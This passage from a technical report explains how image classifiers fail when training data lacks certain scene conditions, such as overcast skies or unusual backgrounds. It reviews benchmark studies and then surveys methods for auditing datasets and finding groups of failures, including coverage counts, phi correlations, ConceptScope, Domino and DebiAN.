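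Some apparent failures of recognition may be labelling errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original ImageNet labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which good models did worst. They did not trace any factor's errors to a shortage in the training images of a class.

### The blue veil in satellite images

The EuroSAT collection contains 27,000 small satellite images in ten classes of land cover. About 3% of them have a bluish cast from uncommon atmospheric conditions. Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases*, call this cast the blue veil and note that it can make a classifier mistake land for water.

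To measure the effect, they trained networks to tell rivers from highways, the two classes with the worst results. The veil appeared in 123 of the 3,750 training images and 63 of the 1,250 test images. Three network designs, each trained repeatedly, all made considerably more errors on the veiled images. They show the error rates only as plots, but the exact size of the difference would be uncertain even with precise figures, because a single mistake among 63 veiled test images changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

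The course of training partly answers whether the veiled images are inherently harder to read or the networks just saw too few of them. The penalty on the test set as a whole levelled off after about 50 epochs (passes through the training images), where a careful developer would normally stop. On the veiled test images, it kept falling until about epoch 145. The networks got better at veiled images without any new ones to learn from, so the veil had not removed the information they needed. A network first trained on ImageNet also did well after the researchers adjusted all its layers on the satellite images.

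The scarcity of veiled training images could explain these results, but the results don't prove it, because no one tested whether adding more would reduce the errors. The researchers also chose the best stopping point using the test images, which inflates the reported performance. They report only a combined total of 123 veiled images for the two classes. If most were rivers, the networks could have learned to associate blue with rivers, while an even split would suggest that they had learned too little about veiled scenes.

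### Backgrounds that researchers planted

Generated images let researchers choose in advance which pairings of subject and scene the training data will lack. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In one version of the training data, 97% of the bulldogs in one batch and 87% in another stood in a jungle, and the rest were on a beach. The other breeds each had their own usual setting and also appeared on the beach. In the test, every bulldog stood in front of mountains, which had appeared in training only with dachshunds.

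In a harder variant, the training images showed bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches or in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains or deserts. The test images swapped these settings. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way. Random guessing among the four breeds would score 25%.

| Network | One setting per breed: easy / medium / hard | Shared settings: easy / medium / hard |
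|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% / 69.9% / 65.7% | 72.5% / 51.4% / 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% / 76.6% / 71.3% | 83.8% / 53.1% / 58.7% |

Accuracy was 98–99% on new images with the training combinations, so the drop is about 15 to 52 percentage points. In five of the six versions, the networks had seen every breed and every test setting during training, but never in the combinations used in the test, so unfamiliar scenery can't explain the loss. The exception is the medium version with one setting per breed, where the test showed corgis in snow, a setting absent from the training images. The other five are examples of a complete gap in one class, like a church collection with no overcast churches.

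The errors were also the kind expected from a classifier that depends on the setting. In the hard version with one setting per breed, the most common error was labeling dachshunds in snow as labradors, which had nearly always appeared in snow in the training images.

The existence of the losses is more informative than their size. Lynch and colleagues searched possible combinations of breed and setting and sorted them into easy, medium and hard by how badly an ordinary classifier did. They do not explain why some combinations are harder. They also chose dog breeds because breeds look alike, and a steeple is presumably easier to recognise than a dog's breed.

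For real photographs, *NICO++* (2022) provides counts of objects in ten labelled contexts, including autumn, winter, dim and dark. The counts show how lopsided a collection can be even when its makers label conditions on purpose. There are 364 penguins in winter scenes but only 50 in autumn and 50 in the dark, against 348, 206 and 386 cars. For a classifier that separates penguins from cars, the log-odds calculation from the church example gives a dark scene a value of

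$$\ln\frac{50/2206}{386/3184}=-1.68$$

where 2,206 and 3,184 are the total numbers of penguins and cars. Darkness would count against "penguin" more heavily than winter, at +0.41, counts for it. These figures describe the images, and an auditor would still have to test whether a classifier uses them.

### When the background alone triggers a class

A classifier that depends on a background can also label an image with an object that isn't in it. Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet for features that cause this error and, with the help of human reviewers, found 322 in 230 classes. Pictures of a bird feeder with no bird were classified as "hummingbird", and pictures of leaves with no animal were classified as "koala". About 15% of the hummingbird training images showed the feeder and another 15% showed part of it, so a feature can cause these errors without appearing in most of a class's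 training images.

For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that contained the feature but not the object, and called the dataset Spurious ImageNet. They scored each classifier on how well it separated these photographs from photographs of the object. For koalas, for example, the score is the chance that a photograph of a koala gets a higher "koala" probability than one with only the leaves. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

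A Vision Transformer trained on the standard ImageNet collection averaged 0.850 over the 100 classes, so it ranked about 15% of such pairs in the wrong order. Other networks trained on the same collection scored between 0.630 and 0.882. These scores overstate how often the problem would occur in practice, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already got wrong. In addition, many of the features are objects, such as graffiti on freight cars, although the houses and river around gondolas are closer to a scene condition.

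Neuhaus and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the training set, since classifiers with quite different designs make the same ones. They have more evidence for some features. For example, water jets appear in training pictures of both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet gives a rough check of this diagnosis. The larger version has separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, which supply the missing counter-examples. The Vision Transformer's score rose from 0.850 to 0.917 with this pre-training. The larger version also differs in many other ways, so the counter-examples may account for only part of the increase. The "flagpole" class still depended strongly on the US flag despite the added flags.

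### Larger and newer models

Larger models and more training data have reduced these failures in some tests but have not eliminated them. In the *Spawrious* tests, moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 63.1% to 70.2%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models with more training data did better on every factor, but their error ratios stayed similar, so they made fewer mistakes but of much the same kinds.

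*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest test of scale. It covers 194 publicly available CLIP-type models with up to 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One of its tests uses UrbanCars, a set of composite images that place a car on an urban or country background next to an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to identify the type of car, and its score is its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object. The table shows the correlation between model size and performance across the 194 models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

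| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be trained on more data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 percentage points on average. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, and scored 4.2 points lower on average. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to performance on UrbanCars. Two models with 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups, where guessing randomly between the two classes would score about 50%.

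The summary figure makes the result for backgrounds look worse than it is. When only the background conflicted with the type of car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49, nearly the same as when nothing conflicted (0.52). It fell to 0.25 when only the second object conflicted and to 0.16 when both did. A church under a grey sky resembles the background case, where larger models tended to be more accurate.

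Sarridis and colleagues put more trust in careful selection of training data. They report that models trained on a curated collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, and they attribute the difference to curation alone. That seems too strong, because the two averages cover different models. In a closer comparison from their own figures, models trained on an unfiltered pool of about a billion images and models trained on a filtered selection from the same source both averaged 62.0%.

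The study does not establish whether gaps in the training data caused the failures. Nobody counted how often sedans appear on country roads in the web images used to train these models, so the shortage is an assumption.

The same is true of a test of more capable systems, which answer questions about pictures in words. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o to pick out errors that a misleading association could explain, and had people check the selection. For each remaining question, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, and kept the question if at least one of three models did 30 percentage points worse with the feature. That left 124 questions, about 1% of the original errors. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine,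 and a model answers that the weather is rainy.

The best of 15 models answered 35.0% of the 124 original questions correctly, while random guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 68% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to selection, since the questions were chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, and it scored only 17.3%. The other models' results are more informative. A model that merely found the pictures confusing should score near chance, so scores below chance suggest that the models share the same misleading associations. Background context accounts for less than 30% of the questions, and most questions involve a second object or something eye-catching in the picture.

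Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising the score of one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37.9% to 51.6%. Further training on generated pictures of some of the associations helped much more. The same model's score on questions about associations left out of this training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn a general ability to use the whole scene.

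One reason for caution is that the held-out set contained only about 25 questions. Another is that the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, and a second model's fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. The researchers suggest that models depend on shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. The models may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would raise their scores on questions where that answer is always wrong.

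Neither study shows how large these failures are in the frontier models of 2026. Yang and colleagues tested systems up to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Sarridis and colleagues left out proprietary models.

### Where the errors fall

Weather and light vary with place and season, so a classifier that depends on them fails some users more often than others. The church classifier's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 59.6% in a mostly overcast winter. In a place that is that cloudy all year, its accuracy would be that low all year, and a single accuracy figure from the developer would not show this.

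Evidence from real places rarely separates the effect of the scene from that of other differences. The ImageNet classifier that did worse on bridegrooms from Pakistan and India may have done so because of their clothing as much as the settings. The same problem arises in wildlife monitoring. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that the accuracy of species classifiers sometimes collapses in a new region, both because the backgrounds change and because the region has species the classifier has never seen. More pictures of familiar animals in varied scenery would not fix the second problem, because the classifier has no class for the new species. The paper's remedy combines a general animal detector with a smaller set of labelled images from the new region, so biologists there still have to label some images before they can rely on the results.

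The image collections used in more recent work can differ in several ways at once. *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a model for recognising wildlife across regions, uses one collection from the African savanna, with 46 classes, and another from the deserts and woodlands of the south-western United States, with 16. The American images also include dark night shots, motion blur and animals pressed against the lens. A classifier that did well on one collection and badly on the other could be failing because of any of these differences.

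Errors are more dangerous on the road, but none of these experiments tested a driving system at night, in fog or in glare, so their error rates should not be applied to driving. Fog and glare also hide objects from a camera, however varied the training images were. To attribute a crash to missing training images, an investigator would therefore need to know both the weather and what the training set contained.

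## Checking the images for missing conditions

An auditor who has the training photographs can check them for missing sky conditions before anyone tests the classifier. Choi and Lim (2025) point out in *ConceptScope* that if the test photographs also lack churches under overcast skies, a count of the training images can reveal the gap but a search through the classifier's mistakes cannot.

### Counting conditions against a minimum

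In the simplest check, the auditor lists the conditions that matter, such as overcast, fog, snow and dusk, and sets a minimum number of photographs for each. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, call a group covered if the dataset contains at least τ images of it, and mostly use τ = 50. They start with images that have no condition labels and determine whether each group is covered, with an exact count for any group that isn't.

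Showing that a condition is covered is cheap, because the auditor can stop after finding 50 overcast churches. Showing that there are fewer than 50 means ruling out nearly every other photograph. Mousavi and colleagues therefore show crowd workers a grid of up to 50 images and ask whether any of them belongs to the group. After a "no", the auditor discards the whole grid. After a "yes", the auditor splits the grid in half and asks again. If the left half gets a "no", the right half must contain an example, so nobody needs to ask about it. The search ends when τ separate sets have each produced a "yes", or when there is nothing left to split. For $N$ images and grids of $n$, the number of questions is at most of the order of

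$$\frac{N}{n}+\tau\log n$$

The researchers tried this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using 1,522 portraits, 215 of which showed women. Workers needed 71 to 75 tasks to establish that the set contained at least 50 women, compared with 284 to 386 when each task showed a single portrait. Of the 660 answers, 1.36% were wrong, and none of the errors changed a final result. But the comparison counts only the number of tasks, and looking through 50 pictures takes longer than looking at one.

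The paper compares these results with a theoretical maximum of 115 tasks, which the formula gives with base-10 logarithms. But the proof establishes the number of tasks only up to a constant factor. With 20 women among 3,000 portraits, the method took 221 tasks, while the same calculation gives 145. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how the number of tasks grows, but not for setting a budget. None of the tests involved weather, and people probably disagree more about whether a sky is overcast than about whether a portrait shows a woman.

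Tagging software is likely to overcount rare conditions, even when it tags most images correctly. On the set with 20 women, the face-analysis program DeepFace classified 96.5% of the portraits correctly, but only 8% of those it labelled as women showed women. Suppose that 40 of 4,000 church photographs are overcast and that a sky tagger is right 95% of the time on both overcast and clear skies. It will tag 38 of the overcast photographs and 198 of the clear ones as overcast. The collection will then appear to have 236 overcast photographs and pass a threshold of 50, which it should fail because it has only 40.

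Mousavi and colleagues keep the tagger but have workers check a sample of its output. If the sample looks good, workers see grids of flagged images and say whether any do *not* belong. On one set of portraits, where DeepFace was almost always right about women, this method reduced the work from 80 tasks to 14 or 17. With less precise taggers, the method sometimes took more tasks than searching without a tagger.

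Checking conditions one at a time can miss the church problem, because a collection may have plenty of churches and plenty of overcast skies but hardly any overcast churches. Mousavi and colleagues look for combinations with too few images even though every broader group containing them has enough. An auditor can include the class in these combinations. If there are enough "church" images and enough "overcast" images but too few "overcast church" images, the gap probably affects one class. A shortage of "overcast" images overall suggests a gap in all classes.

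An absolute minimum is still a crude test. If the running example has 1,000 church photographs, 50 of them are overcast, which just meets the minimum if τ = 50. But half of the photographs of other buildings are overcast, so even an ideal classifier would treat a grey sky as strong evidence against "church". The auditor therefore needs to count the overcast photographs of both churches and other buildings.

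### What 300 photographs can establish

Random sampling is cheaper than searching the whole collection, if the auditor can accept some uncertainty. Suppose the auditor draws 300 church photographs at random and finds no overcast sky. If a share $p$ of the church photographs were overcast, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

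The 95% upper bound on the true share of photographs with overcast skies is about 1%. If the share were larger, a sample of this size would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. Dividing 3 by the number of photographs gives nearly the same bound and is easier to remember. If the auditor uses grids of 50, six answers of "no" are enough to establish this bound.

The 1% bound allows for more overcast photographs in a larger collection. In a collection of 1,000 church photographs, it allows for up to ten, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the collection falls short of a threshold of 50. In a collection of 10,000, it allows for up to 100, so the auditor would have to check about 600 photographs and find no overcast skies to reach the same conclusion. If three of the 300 photographs checked had overcast skies, the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

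The calculation assumes that the images were drawn at random and that workers judged them correctly. The first 300 files in a folder are not a random sample, and may all come from one sunny holiday. If workers overlook half of the overcast skies, the bound doubles to about 2%. The bound also applies only to the collection, and the classifier may be used in quite different weather.

### Finding conditions that nobody listed

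Counting overcast skies is only possible once somebody has thought of the sky. Other audits describe the images first and look for imbalances afterwards.

Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, start with a caption for each image, written by a person or by a model that describes pictures in words. Their software extracts the noun phrases, converts each one to a vector and merges phrases with similar meanings, so that "grey sky" and "cloudy sky" could become one feature. It then records which features occur in each caption and measures how strongly any two go together with the phi coefficient:

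$$\phi=\frac{x_{11}x_{00}-x_{10}x_{01}}{\sqrt{x_{1*}\,x_{0*}\,x_{*0}\,x_{*1}}}$$

Here $x_{11}$ is the number of images with both features, $x_{00}$ the number with neither, and $x_{10}$ and $x_{01}$ the numbers with only one. The terms under the root are the total numbers of images with and without each feature. A value of zero means the features occur together as often as expected by chance.

If a dataset has 1,000 images of churches, 50 of them overcast, and 1,000 images of other buildings, 500 of them overcast, then φ for "church" and "overcast" is −0.50, which should put the pair near the top of the list. A person then reviews the strongest pairs, because many are harmless, such as "church" and "steeple". In MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the method found that buses tended to appear with city streets and cats with couches.

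Captions omit some of what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues compared the captions in MS-COCO with the dataset's own object labels for 20 features and found a correlation of 0.545 (95% interval 0.153 to 0.937). When they compared the links between features instead, the correlation was 0.781 (0.417 to 1.0), so the links seem to hold up even with a fair number of bad captions. Both intervals are wide, as expected with 20 features.

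The church example shows why links might survive incomplete captions. If captions mention only a fifth of the overcast skies, at the same rate for every kind of building, φ shrinks from −0.50 to −0.20 but stays negative. Omissions are more dangerous when their rate varies by building. Someone describing a church may mention the sky behind the spire, while someone describing a warehouse probably won't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find only what the descriptions include.

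*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ConBias, a program that counts how often combinations of concepts appear with each class. It needs a list of the concepts in each image, which can come from existing captions or annotations. ConBias builds a graph with a node for every class and concept, and labels the line between two nodes with the number of images that contain both. It then searches for groups of concepts that occur with every class and compares their counts across classes. It lists each combination with the class that has too few images and the size of the shortfall. In Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs waterbirds with water and landbirds with land, ConBias showed that "beach" and "ocean" appeared together much less often with landbirds.

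ConBias compares only combinations that occur with every class, so if no churches were overcast, it would leave "overcast" out of the comparison and miss the worst possible gap. It also compares numbers of images rather than shares of each class. With 1,000 churches and 4,000 other buildings, half of each overcast, it would report a shortfall of 1,500 overcast churches, even though the sky would not help a classifier tell the two classes apart. An auditor can fix both problems by including zero counts and dividing each count by the size of its class.

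Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how often the diagnosis is right. Their evidence is indirect, since it shows only that classifiers did better after the researchers filled the shortfalls with generated images. On UrbanCars, accuracy on cars in unusual surroundings was 53.2% when they filled shortfalls in combinations of conditions and 51.9% when they corrected only the backgrounds, so counting combinations added little there.

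Choi and Lim's ConceptScope doesn't use captions. It first uses CLIP to represent each small patch of an image as a vector. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a dictionary of many thousands. Training penalizes both rebuilding error and the use of many entries at once, and each entry tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as sand or a turtle's shell. A language model names the entries for readers, but the later steps don't use the names.

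The program then separates what defines a class from what merely accompanies it. It hides the part of the image where a concept appears and measures how much less the picture resembles the class name, according to CLIP. It also hides everything else and measures how much resemblance remains. The average of the two effects is the concept's score:

$$A(c,y)=\frac{1}{2|X_y|}\sum_{x\in X_y}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\text{ without }c)}+\frac{P(y\mid x\text{ with only }c)}{P(y\mid x)}\right]$$

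$X_y$ is the set of images of class $y$, and $P$ is CLIP's similarity score. Concepts with high scores count as part of the object, and the rest count as context. A context concept is called a "bias" concept if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context concepts. Choi and Lim found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle images show the turtle on a beach and only 15% show it under water.

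ConceptScope recognized backgrounds fairly well. On Waterbirds, it reached an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 means no missed or false detections, while a method based on captions from the model LLaVA-NeXT reached 0.57. Choi and Lim also tested ConceptScope on collections with planted biases. For each bias, they retrieved the ten test images that matched it most strongly and measured the share that had the attribute. On versions of NICO++, the share was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best of three earlier methods. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it was 100%, the same as for two of the earlier methods.

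The definition of a bias concept compares concepts only within one class, so in the church case, clear sky could count as a bias of churches, town halls and warehouses even if it were equally common in all three. The auditor has to compare its strength between classes to know whether the sky helps predict the label. CLIP may also associate churches with blue sky. If it does, hiding the sky will lower the resemblance to "church", and the program may treat the sky as part of the object instead of the context.

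### Comparing the collection with a stated expectation

Comparisons between classes say nothing about conditions that every class lacks. For that, the auditor needs a standard from outside the collection. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, ask engineers to write one down as a range for each property that matters. The program then compares these ranges with the ones in the data. If $R_S$ is the range of values in the dataset and $R_T$ the expected range, the overlap index is

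$$V=\pm\frac{\text{length of the part in only one of }R_S\text{ and }R_T}{\text{length of the part in either}}$$

The index is 0 if the expected and actual ranges are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It is negative if the expected range lies inside the actual one, which means the photographs span the full range the team expects. For example, if the team expects churches under 0% to 100% cloud cover and the photographs run from 0% to 30%, the ranges differ over 70 of 100 points, so the index is 0.7.

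By design, the index doesn't depend on how many images lie at each value, so engineers don't have to specify exact proportions. But a few photographs spread between 30% and 100% cloud would bring it close to 0, so the image set in the running example, where 5% of the church photographs are overcast, might pass. Parthasarathy and Johansson accept that the measure is incomplete. A team that knows the weather where it will use the classifier could also compare the share of images at each cloud level with the share it expects there.

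When the images aren't labeled for the property, the researchers simulate images across its expected range and show them to a classifier trained on the dataset. They treat low confidence as a sign that the dataset lacks such images. They tried this on hand-drawn circles and squares, where simulation is easy and a program could measure the true size, position and brightness of every shape. In about 85% of comparisons, the best networks gave a lower confidence score to a simulated shape of a kind missing from the data than to one of a kind the data included.

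They also estimated which values of each property the dataset contained. The average overlap index between the estimated and true ranges was 0.27, compared with 0.57 for the engineers' original expectations. The estimates for brightness, the property most like a scene condition, were poor, at about 0.55. Churches would be much harder to simulate than circles. A classifier might also be unsure about a simulated overcast church because the picture looks artificial, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the photographs lack overcast churches.

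### Training a classifier on the surroundings

An auditor can also test whether the background alone is enough to predict the label. The auditor cuts an object-free patch from every image, trains a new classifier on the patches, and compares its accuracy on held-out patches with random guessing. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes earlier experiments of this kind with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. On Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, a classifier identified the person from an apparently blank piece of background 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by chance.

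On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that includes the class "church", classification from patches was about 17% accurate, compared with 10% by chance. The corner of a church photograph often shows sky, so the sky may have contributed, but Erukude and colleagues do not report accuracy by class. The result shows a weak link between patches and labels in the collection as a whole, but the source of the link is unknown and could be weather, vegetation or the camera.

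For collections without blank background, the same researchers alter the whole image, for example with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail, or a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They reason that these changes should make a classifier less accurate if it relies on the visible objects, but not if it relies on traces of the imaging process. With the wavelet transform, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette but rose from 70% to 80% on the Yale Faces collection. The rise amounts to only two or three portraits, because the researchers tested on 15% of the collection's 165 images.

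These transforms don't help much in finding missing sky conditions, because clouds are as visible as steeples and the transforms should affect both in much the same way. Patches work better, as long as the auditor cuts them from open sky. Blacking out the building instead would leave its outline, which a classifier could use to recognise the steeple.

The table shows how different gaps change the results of the checks in a hypothetical set of 1,000 churches and 1,000 other buildings, with every sky labeled correctly. The last column gives the best accuracy a classifier could reach from the sky alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

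| Overcast share, churches / others | Overcast churches, with a minimum of 50 | φ between "church" and "overcast" | Best accuracy from sky alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 50% | 50, passes | −0.50 | 72.5% |
| 0% / 50% | 0, fails | −0.58 | 75% |
| 40% / 80% | 400, passes | −0.41 | 70% |
| 1% / 1% | 10, fails | 0 | 50% |

A minimum count catches the shortage in the last row, which the comparisons between classes miss. But it passes the collections in the first and third rows, where the sky is strongly associated with the label. An auditor therefore needs at least one check of each kind.

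### From the images to the classifier

Even a perfect count of the training images can't show how much a missing group will affect the classifier's accuracy. Mousavi and colleagues found different effects in two experiments. In one, they trained a network to tell open eyes from closed ones using 26,480 images of people without glasses. Its average accuracy was 91.5% overall and 81% for people with glasses. In the other, they trained networks to classify gender using only white people's faces, and accuracy for Black people was just one percentage point lower. In both cases, a coverage audit would have reported that the training set had no images of the missing group.

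These gaps affected every class, so the experiments do not measure reliance on a spurious correlation. Many teams start from a network that someone else trained, so even if an audit finds no gaps in a team's own images, there may be gaps in the images used to train the original network.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Providers must look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and for gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. They must also take account of the geographical and other settings in which people will use the system, which could plausibly include the local weather. The article does not set a minimum number of examples or prescribe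 a method for checking the data.

A church classifier for a photo archive would almost certainly not count as high-risk. For systems that do, an amending law has postponed the duties, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

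## Finding groups of failures in images that lack condition labels

After counting clear and overcast skies in the training collection, the auditor can examine the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 test photographs of churches with correct class labels but no record of the weather, and 50 of them show overcast skies. If the classifier recognises 98% of the churches under clear skies and 50% of those under overcast skies, as in the earlier example, it misses 19 of the first group and 25 of the second. The auditor has to look through these 44 mistakes and notice that more than half show overcast skies.

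Slice discovery automates this search. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) start from a trained classifier and a set of images with class labels. They look for groups of images that a person would recognise as sharing something and on which the classifier is less accurate than on other images by more than a chosen margin. For the networks they trained, they set this margin at 10 percentage points. These criteria exclude a random handful of missed churches, which have no common theme, and churches with red doors if the classifier recognises them well.

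In most methods, a network turns each image into a vector, or embedding, so that similar images lie close together. The software combines these vectors with a measure of the classifier's performance, such as its errors, its confidence or its loss on each image. It then searches for groups of neighbouring images on which the classifier did badly, and a person or a language tool describes what the images in each group share. The images should come from outside the training set, since the classifier may have memorised the exceptions there.

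Photographs that share a grey sky are easy to group only if the embedding places them close together. The embedding can come from the classifier's own last internal layer, but Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, prefer CLIP, because a classifier that has memorised a few unusual training images may represent similar test images quite differently. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP beat the classifier's own layer by nearly 15 percentage points on average in natural images, but by much less when the failures came from a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on the sky has to represent it, but if cloudy photographs were missing from every class, the classifier would have had less reason to represent cloud, and CLIP is probably the safer choice.

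### Searching for a cluster of mistakes

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, propose, looks for one dense region of the classifier's own embedding where the average penalty is high. Let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $\ell_i$ its penalty. The method chooses a centre $\mu$ and a sharpness $\tau$ to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i\ge S,\qquad k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right)$$

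The weight $k_i$ is 1 for an image at the centre and falls to zero further away. The minimum size $S$ prevents the region from shrinking to the single image with the highest penalty. After finding a region, the software lowers the penalties of the images in it and searches again, so that the next region covers different mistakes.

d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the images. Small regions showed no common theme and large ones took in too much, so they settled on 2% for photographs. If the auditor's test set contains 1,000 churches and 1,000 other buildings, 2% is 40 images, which suits a group of 50 overcast churches. At 10%, the region would have to include at least 200 images, and at least 150 of them would be something else. An auditor who doesn't know how large the group is has to guess, or try several sizes.

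On a network that predicts gender from portraits, successive regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black people's faces in poor light, and Asian people's faces. Poor light is a scene condition, so the method can evidently find a condition that nobody had labelled. But the researchers judged the regions by eye, which does not show how often the method overlooks a problem. They also looked at the images with the highest penalties and found little structure. In ImageNet, many of these images had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a slice of pizza.

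Domino sorts all the images into groups at once. It uses CLIP vectors $z_i$, class labels $y_i$ and the classifier's answers $\hat y_i$, and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups, each with its own typical values. The fit maximises

$$\sum_i\ln\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ means that an image belongs to group $j$. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the errors matter. At zero, the labels and answers drop out and the groups depend on appearance alone. With a high value, the software mostly sorts images by type of error, however different they look. In between, one group might consist of grey photographs labelled "church" that the classifier called "other".

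Eyuboglu and colleagues score a method by its precision at 10, which is the share of the ten images most typical of a discovered group that belong to the true group. One of their comparison methods sorts the images by true class and predicted class without any clustering, so all the missed churches end up in one group. On failures caused by a correlation, this simpler method scored higher than Domino's mixture model.

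In the church example, 25 of the 44 missed churches are overcast, so ten drawn at random from them would have a precision of 0.57 on average. Only 25 of the 956 recognised churches, or 2.6%, are overcast. An auditor who compared the two groups side by side would probably see the difference without any software. Clustering is more useful when churches are missed for many different reasons, or when thousands are missed.

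### Dividing a class by its errors

Another way to find what the failures share is to look for a direction in the embedding along which a class gets harder to classify. For each class, Jain and colleagues train a linear support vector machine on the images' CLIP vectors, which places a flat boundary between the images the classifier got right and those it got wrong. A flat boundary cannot bend around individual mistakes, so it has to reflect some property that many of them share. If cloud explains many of the errors, the church images on the "wrong" side should get greyer with distance from the boundary.

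Jain and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicts whether a person is old or young, after strengthening the correlation between age and sex in its training portraits. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. The method can also detect consistent failures without condition labels, by testing how well the boundary predicts errors on images left out of its fitting. A high score means the failures are consistent, and the score rose with the strength of the correlation.

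The support vector machine finds only one direction per class. If the classifier misses both churches under overcast skies and churches covered in scaffolding, the direction may mix the two.

DebiAN, the system in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trains a second network to split the images of a class into two groups, A and B, on which the classifier's average confidence in the right answer differs as much as possible. For an audit, the classifier itself stays fixed. The second network minimises

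$$-\ln\left|\bar P_A-\bar P_B\right|-\ln\left(1-|2s-1|\right)$$

where $\bar P_A$ and $\bar P_B$ are the average probabilities of the correct class and $s$ is the share of images in group A. The last term penalises uneven splits, because otherwise the network could put every image in one group.

That penalty causes trouble when the condition is rare. Suppose the classifier gives every clear church a probability of 0.93 and every overcast one 0.42. If group A contains exactly the 50 overcast churches, the difference is 0.51 and the total is 2.98. If group A also contains 450 clear churches, the difference falls to 0.051, but the total is still 2.98 because the split is now even. The objective therefore scores both splits equally, although 90% of the images in the second version of group A show clear skies. The DebiAN researchers acknowledge that the penalty can make the right split harder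 to find, although it slightly improved their results on coloured digits.

On scene photographs, DebiAN's splits showed that a classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin-size beds and on outdoor restaurants. A bed is part of what defines a bedroom, so such a split can reflect the object as well as the setting. The researchers interpreted the splits by looking at example images and maps of the image areas that most influenced the second network.

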